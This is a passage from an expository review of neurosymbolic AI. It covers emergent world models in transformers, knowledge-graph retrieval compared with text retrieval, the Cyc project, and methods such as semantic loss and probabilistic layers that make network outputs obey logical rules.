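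A world model is explicit if it is, in Marcus's words, "directly represented and readily shared". SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd described in 1971, kept a record of the position and properties of each block in a stack, and reasoned from that record. A video game keeps a similar record of a character's location, health and possessions, and a programmer can find the entry for health and change it. A neural network may also contain a model, but only as a pattern in its activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. Researchers have to search for that pattern.

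Marcus argues that systems without detailed, structured models will get some things right through correlations but will fail when circumstances differ from their training. The dry-cleaning failure and the Breakout experiment suggest at most that a reliable system needs some model, not that the model must be explicit.

Correct answers wouldn't do much to prove that a network has a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. They define a world model by what is inside the network. A simple function must be able to compute the state from the activations, but an equally simple function must not be able to compute it from the raw input, or the network hasn't learned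 anything. The second condition matters because counts of which words occur together already contain rough information about some geography, so finding geography inside a language model doesn't show that the model worked it out.

### A board inside an Othello network

The best-known evidence that world models emerge comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as C5 or D6. They gave the network no rules and no board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It hadn't memorised the games, because a network trained without any game that began at C5, one of the four possible openings, made illegal predictions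 only 0.02% of the time.

To look for a board, they used a probe, a small separate network that learns to predict from the activations whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when applied to an untrained network. This leaves open the possibility that the probe itself was working out the board, a caution that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats. Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a simple probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

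A probe can show that a network's activations contain information without showing that the network uses it. Li and colleagues tested for use by changing the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then comparing the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. This is better evidence of generalisation than accuracy on new games, because no training game could have contained those positions. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer.

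*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that the finding holds across architectures and that networks trained on chess show something similar. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the Othello network often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board, probably through a shortcut that works when few squares are empty. Editing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so the network seems to use the shortcut and the board in parallel.

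### Directions without a map

A network that predicts legal moves may still have a bad model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an invented game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A move is illegal only if the column is full, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

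Two proposed tests look beyond the next move. The first checks whether a network treats two histories alike if they lead to the same state. A taxi that drives north and then east may reach the same corner as one that drives east and then north, and the same routes are then open to both. The second checks whether the network distinguishes histories that lead to different states. A theorem from formal language theory guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence of events is possible from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

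The tests were applied to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in the data. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, with no map. One network learned from shortest routes and another from routes that wandered at random. The first network found the shortest path on 97% of new trips. Software then introduced detours by replacing each of the network's turns, with a fixed probability, with a random legal one.

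| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Same state treated alike (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Different states distinguished (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 97% |

The 69% success rate overstates how well the network handled detours. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of trips would include one. The failure rate rose by almost the same amount, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail.

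Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes that the network trained on random walks produced. It had streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers over other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone didn't explain the network's map. Language models had a similar weakness on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues alike when they left the same arrangements possible.

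In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network trained on random routes and found a good map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. In 200 trials, they changed the position recorded in the activations to an intersection one move from the destination. The network chose the right move from the new position in 93% of these trials, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection instead.

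By their account, the failures come from how the network stores the map. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in its vectors, so they interfere with one another. When a ride has been long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and another intersection's signal can take over. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the true one.

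This changes the diagnosis for only one of the two networks. In the other, which was trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard. As Vafa and colleagues had said, that network gave excellent directions but had learned a poor map.

A taxi passenger is just as badly off when the network loses track of its position as when its map is wrong. Beckmann and colleagues reduced the errors by reinforcing the correct position inside the network after every move. The share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under severe detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This repair needs a reliable source for the correct position, which an ordinary map program could provide. It therefore gives some support to the whole-system reading, although the network still made mistakes after the repair.

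### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

A network can also learn a model that works for one purpose but not for another. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on two bodies' masses and the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in where the planets went next.

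To test whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers trained it a little further on a few examples of a new task and examined how it filled in the rest. The network did not treat planets in similar states (masses, relative positions and velocities) alike, as it should have if it had learned the underlying state. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force on each planet, then used software to find a formula that matched its predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The software found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) for one sample of solar systems and a different formula for each of the other four, and all five formulas were nonsense. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a simple method that was given the true state.

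Three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, also did poorly when given a planet's positions and 10 of the 450 force values and asked to predict the rest. Their training data presumably included Newton's law many times, but the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models had to infer what they were predicting.

Vafa and colleagues got more mixed results when they applied their method to Othello. Networks that they retrained to output the whole board often got squares wrong, but the wrong board tended to allow exactly the same moves as the right one. This suggests that the networks rely on whatever part of the board determines the legal moves. Learning the game still helped with other tasks. After further training to predict which player had more discs, a transformer that had already learned Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

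The failure on orbits came partly from the network's design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. They used continuous numbers instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The new network predicted orbits well. It had learned Kepler's model, and its activations encoded the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly. When they limited the network to the last two positions, its activations encoded the force almost perfectly instead.

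Networks that could use more of the past made better long-range predictions, so rewarding accuracy alone would favour the ellipses. But if a second star passes through the planetary system, the ellipses no longer predict the orbits, whereas Newton's law still applies. If an AI system has to cope with unfamiliar conditions, it matters which of two accurate models it has learned.

None of the three changes added a symbol or a formula, so the experiment counts against the claim that designers must build in symbolic machinery. Still, the change that produced Newton's force reflects a fact about mechanics, that over a short interval a planet's next position depends only on its last two. A designer who didn't know this might have been satisfied with the predictions and stopped at the ellipses. Liu and colleagues also probed the network for the force but didn't edit the force to see whether the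 predictions changed, so they showed that the network represents the force, but not that it uses the force to make predictions.

### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun also wants machines to have world models, but to learn the contents without hand-written symbols. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an observation such as a video frame into a vector. Another, the predictor, estimates the next frame's vector from that vector and, in versions meant for planning, an action such as moving a robot's arm to the left. Training reduces the distance between this estimate and the encoder's vector for the real next frame.

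Because the system predicts vectors instead of pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. To plan, it can try out sequences of actions in the predictor and choose the one that ends closest to its goal. Researchers have to prevent a well-known failure in which the encoder turns every frame into the same vector, so the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. In 2026, LeCun and four colleagues presented LeWorldModel, a version that learns directly from pixels and that they describe as stable. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) cites it among recent work on learned models.

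In such a system, the engineers know where the world model is because they designed a part to hold it. Li and colleagues contrast this with world models that emerge unplanned in a network trained for another task. But the state is still a vector, so nobody can look up where the cup is as they could look up a block's position in SHRDLU. If such a system were reliable, it would be evidence against the built-in reading, even though its designers deliberately gave it a world model.

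In the Manhattan experiments, Beckmann and colleagues ran a small test of a related idea. They compared two networks of the same size, one trained only to predict the next turn and one trained to predict its own next internal state as well. They could read the correct next intersection from the second network's activations 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the first. Despite its more accurate map, the second network drove only slightly better, with 97.3% of rides free of illegal turns against 96.7%, and 78.5% success under detours against 77.5%. The experiment did not use LeCun's architecture, and a street grid is far simpler than video.

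Interactive video models instead generate the next frames of a scene in response to a user's controls. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes three levels of achievement for models meant to guide action. A plausible model keeps its states consistent, so a cup is still on the table when the camera turns away and back. A controllable model also responds correctly to interventions, so the cup falls if someone pushes it over the edge. An actionable model improves decisions, such as by helping a robot choose a safer way to clear the table. A convincing video is evidence only that the model is plausible for the length of that video.

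### What an explicit model buys and what it costs

When a street in Manhattan closes, the owner of an ordinary map program can delete one entry and check that it is gone. Every later route will then avoid that street. An emergent model can also be changed, as the Othello edits show, but someone first has to find where the network stores the relevant fact and confirm that the network uses it. Beckmann and colleagues' analysis covers one network in a world of a few thousand places.

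A program that chooses its next action only from an explicit record will also make the same choice after any two histories that leave the same record. It therefore passes the first of Vafa and colleagues' tests by construction, whereas the best taxi network in that study scored 0.50. Two drivers at the same corner may still be treated differently if one program has misread a turn, because their records may differ.

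The first drawback of a written world model is its limited coverage. SHRDLU could keep perfect track of blocks because its world contained little else, and Cyc could reason about *Romeo and Juliet* only after people had translated the plot into logic. Marcus suspected that Cyc would be brittle even then, because so much depended on exactly how they had translated it. Someone also has to keep the model up to date as streets close and people move house, and an outdated entry looks just like a current one.

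Errors in perception may be the hardest problem, because an explicit model of a scene gets its entries from perception. Marcus gives the example of ripples on water that look vaguely like a car. Normally they are just ripples, since cars don't float, but in a gangster film somebody may have pushed a car into the river. A system has to reason about the scene before it can decide what to record, and he acknowledged in 2020 that nobody had automated this. Driving software faces the same difficulty with everything its cameras pick up, and flawless reasoning will not help if it has recorded a pedestrian as a signpost.

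Some newer systems have a language model write the state down in words. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes WebDreamer, which predicts in text what each possible click on a web page would do before choosing one. People can read and correct these predictions, although the survey says that models of this kind have significant limitations. Because the language model also writes the updates, nothing ensures that a new description agrees with the previous one.

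Another way to divide the work is to have the network interpret the input and a program keep the record. In the dry cleaning example, the network would turn the sentence into an event (clothes, dropped off, cleaner's), and the program would store the clothes' new location until another event changed it. The network could still misread "have yet to pick them up" as "have picked them up", and the program would then store the wrong location, but someone could read the line containing the mistake and correct it.

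## Knowledge graphs as a source of facts for language models

In the dry-cleaning example, a network could interpret the sentence while a program kept the record. The same division could apply to facts in general. A language model's knowledge of Paris or aspirin is spread through its weights, so nobody can look up an entry, see where it came from or easily correct it. Many neurosymbolic researchers therefore want the model to take its facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, relation and object. The model would then mainly interpret questions and word answers. *A Survey of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Customized Large Language Models* (2025) lists two advantages: people can trace which entries led to an answer, and they can add a fact without reindexing the others.

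In *NeuroSymbolic AI for Legal AI-TRISM*, Tilwani, Saxena and colleagues (2026) propose using a knowledge graph to supply legal facts to language models. They give the example of a tenant whose heating fails in winter. A model may correctly state that tenants can generally withhold rent over serious defects but omit that a particular state requires written notice first. A graph could store each requirement with its jurisdiction and source. The graph is still only a plan, and the improvement they measured came from a system of neural networks that retrieves text. That system had a hallucination rate of under 40%, compared with about 75% for a specialised legal model.

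### A question that needs two facts

Marcus gives two examples of facts that are easy to store: Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky, and Kentucky's capital is Frankfort. Combining them gives the answer to "What is the capital of the state where Lincoln was born?" A large model can already answer this, but questions about a company's suppliers or a hospital's patients require the same steps.

1. The language model picks out what the question mentions ("Lincoln") and the relations it asks about (birthplace and capital).
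2. Software matches "Lincoln" to an entry in the graph. It has to choose the president rather than the car brand or the capital of Nebraska.
3. The model writes a query or fills in a ready-made one. This query asks for an x and a y such that (Abraham Lincoln, born in, x) and (x, capital, y) are both in the graph.
4. The database retrieves the triples that fit, binding x to Kentucky and y to Frankfort.
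5. The model puts the result into a sentence and cites the two triples as the path to the answer.

Only the database search in step 4 is pure symbol manipulation, and it works the same way for any person and any state. The other steps rely at least partly on a neural network.

Many systems retrieve facts without an exact query. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which software starts from each entity the model has named, collects up to 100 paths of at most two links, and gives them all to the model as text. The model then has to find the relevant path itself.

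### Passages of text, and graphs made from them

The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which needs no graph. Software cuts documents into passages, turns each passage and the question into vectors, and gives the model the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. For the Lincoln question, it would probably find a passage about his birth in Kentucky. But the passage that names Frankfort as the capital may not mention Lincoln, and a passage about Lincoln, the capital of Nebraska, may rank higher. A system that can search repeatedly could avoid this problem by searching for Kentucky next.

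Most organisations have documents rather than triples, so somebody has to build the graph. GraphRAG, a method from Microsoft, uses a language model for this. The model reads each passage and lists its entities and relations, and software joins the lists into one graph. A clustering algorithm then groups closely linked entities into "communities" and combines these into larger ones. The model writes a summary of each community.

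For a specific question, GraphRAG's local search retrieves the matching entities, their neighbours and the summaries of small communities. Its global search uses the summaries of large communities and suits broad questions, such as what a thousand customer complaints have in common, which no single passage answers. (Researchers also use "GraphRAG" for the whole family of methods that retrieve from graphs.)

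### Graph retrieval against text retrieval

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison. Every method received the same documents, cut into passages of about 256 tokens, and used the same model to write the answers, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs. The first two columns of the table give F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer, and the last gives accuracy.

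| Method | Natural Questions (one fact) | HotpotQA (several facts) | MultiHop-RAG (mostly several facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0% |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2% |
| Triples with their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4% |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3% |

Text retrieval was best for questions that needed a single fact, and the better graph methods were about three points ahead on questions that needed several. HippoRAG2, the best graph method, uses its graph only to choose passages and then gives the model the original text. Models given only triples did very badly, partly because the graph contained only about 66% of the answers to the first two sets of questions.

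The differences were larger for some kinds of question. On MultiHop-RAG's questions about time, local search scored 50.6% and text retrieval 30.7%. But both kinds of graph search did worse than text retrieval when the documents did not contain the answer and the model should have said so, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to make models more trustworthy. Text retrieval was right on 96% of these questions, local search on 80% and global search on 19%.

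Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, argue that most tests are too easy to show what graphs can do, because their questions need only two look-ups in a row, such as finding a company's founder and then the founder's birthplace. They wrote harder questions about novels and medical guidelines. On the novels, the best of seven graph methods scored 60% on simple facts, compared with 61% for text retrieval, but led by 53% to 43% on complex reasoning and by 64% to 51% on summaries. On the medical guidelines, the lead on complex reasoning was only 62% to 59%. Picking the best of seven methods after the test also favors graphs. Microsoft's own GraphRAG scored 47% on the medical reasoning questions, well below text retrieval, and its local search used about 39,000 tokens per question, compared with about 900 for text retrieval.

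If a model can search text repeatedly, it might not need a graph. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* with small Qwen2.5 models. On questions that needed several facts, the best graph method beat text retrieval by 27.2 points with a single search and by 26.6 points on average when the model could keep searching. These gaps are surprisingly large. With a single search on HotpotQA, the gap was 28 points, compared with three in Han and colleagues' study, although the two teams scored answers differently. Fan and colleagues used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for text search, and their main text doesn't make clear whether the graphs covered the same material. If the graphs covered a smaller collection, the right facts would have been easier to find.

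Chen and colleagues' experiment tests the original proposal more fairly because it included a graph from an existing medical database, rather than one a model had extracted from the documents. The database had about 129,000 entities and 8.1 million relations. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout and measured how often the first entity in its answer was correct.

| What the model could use | First answer correct |
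|---|---|
| Existing graph only | 14% |
| Documents and a machine-built graph | 56% |
| Documents only | 61% |
| Documents and the existing graph | 64% |
| Documents with each entity's relations added as text | 70% |
| Documents, with repeated searches | 69% |
| Documents and the existing graph, with repeated searches | 61% |

The relations were useful, but they helped most when the researchers added them as text to the end of each document. Based on the percentages, the test appears to have had 109 questions, so the gap between 64% and 70% is only six questions. Even so, the results provide no evidence that searching the graph was better than reading its contents as text.

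### Company databases with and without a graph

The best-known evidence for knowledge graphs in business comes from Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*. They tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance company's database. First they gave the model the definitions of 13 tables and had it write queries in SQL, the standard database language. Then they gave it an ontology, a formal description of claims, policies and how they are related, and had it write queries for a knowledge graph. Software translated these queries into SQL and ran them on the same data. Accuracy was 16.7% with SQL and 54.2% with the graph. On questions that needed more than four tables, accuracy was zero with SQL and between 36% and 39% with the graph.

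Both conditions used the same facts, so the graph helped by supplying the meaning of the tables. All three researchers worked for data.world, whose platform ran the queries.

Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, reran 11 of the questions 20 times each with newer models. They work for dbt Labs and were testing its "semantic layer", a curated catalogue of business measures rather than a store of triples. The model chooses a measure, such as total loss, and how to break it down, and then ordinary code writes the SQL.

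| Model | SQL written by the model | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 32.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, three tables added | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, three tables added | 84.1% | 100% |

The advantage shrank from 28 points to 8 on the original tables. With three extra tables that joined some of the originals, it was between 8 and 16 points. Without those tables, the semantic layer could not express three of the 11 questions and always failed on them, while GPT-5.3 Codex answered all three correctly in SQL every time.

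Ganz and Perigaud say that the layer returns an error message when it fails, whereas a model writing SQL can return a plausible wrong number. This helps an auditor, but the guarantee holds only if the model chooses the right measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 87% on questions the layer could answer.

A written explanation may provide much of the same benefit. Rumiantsau (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested three frontier models with and without a document that defined the business terms. The document, rather than the choice of model, accounted for essentially all the significant differences in accuracy. Like Chen and colleagues' results, this suggests that models benefit when the right knowledge is stated explicitly, but it does not suggest that the knowledge must be in symbolic form.

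Long contexts might also remove the need for retrieval, since a model could read the whole collection. Ganz and Perigaud came close to testing this, because the models that wrote SQL were given the entire database description and still did worse. However, the description covered only 15 tables, and they note that providing all of it would not be practical for much larger databases. Han and colleagues tested retrieval from long documents, but did not include a model that read everything. HippoRAG2 scored 40% and text retrieval 35% when the answer was spread over several documents, but with only one document, HippoRAG2 scored 34% and text retrieval 38%. All four comparisons of graph and text retrieval used models well behind those of late 2026, so the graphs' lead on complicated questions may not have lasted.

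### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a system matches entities correctly 95% of the time, retrieves the right triples 90% of the time and uses them correctly 90% of the time. If the stages fail independently, it will be right 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 77% of the time, even if every fact in the database is true. Real failures are not independent, and if the same difficult questions cause errors at every stage, accuracy will be higher than 77%. It still can't exceed 90% unless the model sometimes answers correctly from memory when retrieval fails.

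A wrong match is hard to notice because every later step can still work correctly. If the software takes "Lincoln" to mean the city, it will answer a question about Lincoln's age with the age of the city, and the citation will be accurate.

Facts can also be missing or out of date. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls updating or correcting outdated graphs a major challenge. The claim that updating is easy holds for adding a triple, but not for finding the old triples it makes false. If Kentucky moved its capital, somebody could add the new city in seconds, but the graph would list two capitals until somebody deleted the old entry.

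When a language model builds the knowledge graph, its reading errors become entries that look the same as correct ones. This may be why Chen and colleagues' system did worse with a machine-built graph than with documents alone. Using a stronger model to build the graph helps only in some respects. When Han and colleagues built theirs with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on MultiHop-RAG with a larger Llama model rose from 71% to 75%, but accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell from 89% to 81%.

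The model may also fail to use what it receives. In one of Chen and colleagues' set-ups, the system retrieved 83.5% of the correct entities, but the model included only 47.9% in its answers. The entities it used appeared on average about a tenth of the way through the retrieved material, while those it missed appeared more than a third of the way through. Retrieving more material therefore brought in more correct entities but did not make the model much more likely to use them.

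### Cyc

Google's Knowledge Graph holds more than 500 billion facts, according to Scientific American, but such databases mostly leave out common sense. Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984, is the largest attempt to write common sense down by hand. Its staff read random sentences and asked what the writer assumed readers already knew. In a sentence about a horse that entered a barn "while its head was still wet", the head belongs to the horse, so they recorded that horses have heads and barns don't. They then looked for the most general version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads".

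Cyc's staff linked it to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. This saved them from recording separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for about a hundred million pairs of living things. The whole project still took about 2,000 person-years over four decades.

Cyc originally stored its knowledge in a form much like today's knowledge graphs. Lenat and Marcus say that this proved too limited within several years because it could not express, for example, that one government wants another to worry about what a third will do. A richer logic could express such statements, but reasoning with it was extremely slow, so the team added more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. They kept the general theorem prover as a last resort, but eventually turned it off after it timed out on more than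 a million queries in a row.

Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, said that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea". Scientific American reports her view that explicit rules can help an AI generalise but lose accuracy where there are many exceptions (not all people love their children, for example).

Cyc allows for exceptions. If most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard living in Vitoria, Cyc generates an argument for each language and selects the more specific one, which supports Basque. This partly answers Kaelbling's objection, but someone has to think of each exception and enter it. A reliable system also needs a known success rate, and selecting one argument over another doesn't show how often the selected one is wrong.

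Cyc is a less conclusive test of hand-built knowledge than its size suggests, because its benefits are unclear even though its cost is clear. Marcus wrote in 2020 that most people who had heard of Cyc considered it a failure, but that its developers had published too little for others to evaluate it easily. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* suggests that Cyc had little influence partly because it was a closed system.

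A language model that could translate English into Cyc's formal language, CycL, would greatly reduce that cost. Lenat and Marcus report asking GPT-3 to translate a question that began "Did you touch a blue object" and then specified the French capital and a date in September 2022. The result amazed the Cyc team at first glance because it had the right sort of brackets, variables and relations. But it had the date touching the blue object, left out "you", and got several relation names wrong.

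Lenat and Marcus thought such output might still be useful as a first draft for Cyc to repair. Brandon Colelough, the Maryland computer scientist, called it "absolutely garbage" and took it as proof that simply joining a neural network to a symbolic engine is pointless. One sentence by an early model doesn't justify that conclusion, especially since the models Ganz and Perigaud tested wrote correct SQL about twice as often as GPT-4 had. The episode is better evidence of a risk that remains with newer models. A formal statement can look right but mean something else, and the symbolic engine will then reason from the wrong statement.

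### Meaning, or a source to check

Marcus described GPT-2 as "a model of word usage, not a model of ideas". He compared it to Nigel Richards, who won a French Scrabble tournament without knowing French. A knowledge graph doesn't obviously fix this. If somebody replaced every name in the graph with a code, so that (Kentucky, capital, Frankfort) became (E17, R4, E52), every query would work as before. The connection between E17 and a place with roads and horses comes from the people who maintain and read the graph. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem.

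Cyc stores many rules about how things behave as well as facts about them. Its symbols have some meaning if meaning comes from the inferences a symbol supports, but none if meaning requires seeing or handling the things themselves. An explicit store of knowledge is useful either way, because people can check an answer against it.

People can also check a retrieved passage, and it can preserve details that a triple leaves out. Tilwani and colleagues showed GPT-4 a contract in which Party A must compensate Party B for third-party claims, except those arising from Party B's gross negligence or wilful misconduct. When they asked whether Party A had to cover all such claims, GPT-4 answered yes. A graph that stored the clause as (Party A, compensates, Party B) would seem to confirm this answer, but anyone who read the clause would find the exception.

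## Forcing a network's outputs to obey logical rules

Giving a network a rule to read doesn't ensure that its answer follows the rule, as GPT-4's mistake about the compensation clause showed. Many neurosymbolic researchers therefore impose rules on the output. They can penalise a network during training whenever its outputs break a rule, add a final layer whose outputs always satisfy the rule, or run software that blocks forbidden words while a language model writes. Chiatti and colleagues rank such methods by the assurance they provide, from networks trained without requirements to networks that meet them by design. A training penalty provides weaker assurance than a layer or filter that prevents violations.

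### A penalty for breaking the rule

Suppose a network looks at a photo of one animal and gives separate probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.1 for horse. If the three outputs are independent, there is a 30% chance that it reports both a cat and a dog. The rule is that exactly one of the three must be true, and three combinations satisfy it:

- cat only: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27
- dog only: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18
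- horse only: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02

The network therefore obeys the rule with probability 0.47. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed using minus the logarithm of this probability as a penalty. Here it is −ln 0.47, or about 0.76. For any rule, the formula is

semantic loss = −log Σ (product of pᵢ for outputs that are true × product of 1 − pᵢ for outputs that are false),

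where the sum covers every combination that satisfies the rule. The loss is zero when the network is certain to obey the rule, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Developers multiply it by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary training error.

In the example, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to lower the probabilities of horse and dog. Once they have fallen a little, raising the probability of cat helps too, so the penalty alone pushes the network towards a confident "cat". The penalty would do the same if the animal were a dog, because the rule doesn't depend on which answer is right.

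This push towards a definite answer can still be useful when most of the training data has no labels. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and thousands of unlabelled ones, semantic loss raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. Most of that gain probably came from making the network more confident rather than from logic, since an older penalty that only discouraged uncertainty raised accuracy to 96.3%. When every image had a label, semantic loss made almost no difference.

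A harder task gave Xu and colleagues clearer evidence that the rule itself helped. A network had to mark the shortest path through a small grid. Without the penalty, it classified 85.9% of the individual links correctly, but only 7.0% of its outputs formed a path from start to finish. Adding the penalty raised that share to 69.9%, and raised the share of completely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. Nearly a third of the outputs still broke the rule, because the penalty acts only during training.

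### Fuzzy truth and exact probability

Logic Tensor Networks also turn rules into a training penalty, but they treat an output of 0.6 as a degree of truth rather than a probability. In their usual version, if A and B have truth values a and b, then "A and B" has the value a × b, "not A" has 1 − a, and "A or B" has a + b − ab. Training then raises the truth value of the whole rule. This can take less computation than adding up every combination, but the result depends on how the rule is written. In the example, "At least one animal, and no two together" has a truth value of 0.51, while "Cat only, or dog only, or horse only", which means the same thing, has 0.41. The true probability is 0.47.

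The difference can matter in practice. Xu and colleagues tried a related fuzzy method on the rule that each image has exactly one label. One way of writing the rule gave a truth value of 1 whatever the network's outputs were. Another stayed within 0.01 of 1, which left the network nothing useful to learn from.

DeepProbLog keeps exact probabilities. A programmer writes the rules in a language based on Prolog, a logic programming language, and a neural network supplies the probabilities of the basic facts. The program calculates the probability of an answer by adding the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that make it true. If asked whether the photo shows exactly one animal, it would give "yes" a probability of 0.47, and training on "yes" would reduce the loss from −ln 0.47, just as training with semantic loss does. But DeepProbLog also uses its rules after training. Marconato,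 Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that an answer that contradicts the rules then has a probability of exactly zero. Logic Tensor Networks also use their rules when answering, but their answers can still break them.

### A layer that cannot break the rule

A semantic probabilistic layer applies a similar guarantee directly to a network's outputs. It gives every forbidden combination a probability of zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

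new probability = (old probability × 1 if the rule holds, or 0 if it doesn't) ÷ total probability of the allowed combinations.

Dividing 0.27, 0.18 and 0.02 by 0.47 gives 0.57 for cat, 0.38 for dog and 0.04 for horse. Combinations with two or more animals, or with none, now have zero probability. The real layer can also start from probabilities that depend on one another instead of three independent ones.

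In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) compared the layer with semantic loss on the small grid and on maps from the computer game Warcraft II. On the maps, a network had to mark the route that was easiest to travel from one corner to the opposite one, given an image of the terrain.

| | Small grid: valid path | Small grid: fully correct | Warcraft: valid path | Warcraft: fully correct |
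|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 7.0% | 5.6% | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| With semantic loss | 75.2% | 28.5% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| With the layer | 100% | 37.6% | 100% | 78.2% |

The layer made the network more accurate and its outputs followed the rules more often. On the Warcraft maps, it helped far more than the penalty did. This is a good reason for developers to build symbolic components into a model when they can state a rule precisely and need it to hold every time.

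The difficulty is the cost of adding up the allowed combinations. A Warcraft map has 144 squares, each either on the route or off it, which makes 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³. No computer could list them. Instead, researchers compile the rule into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results. For the three animals, a program can go through the outputs one at a time and keep just two numbers:

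| After | Probability of none so far | Probability of exactly one so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Dog (0.5) | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Horse (0.1) | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.47 |

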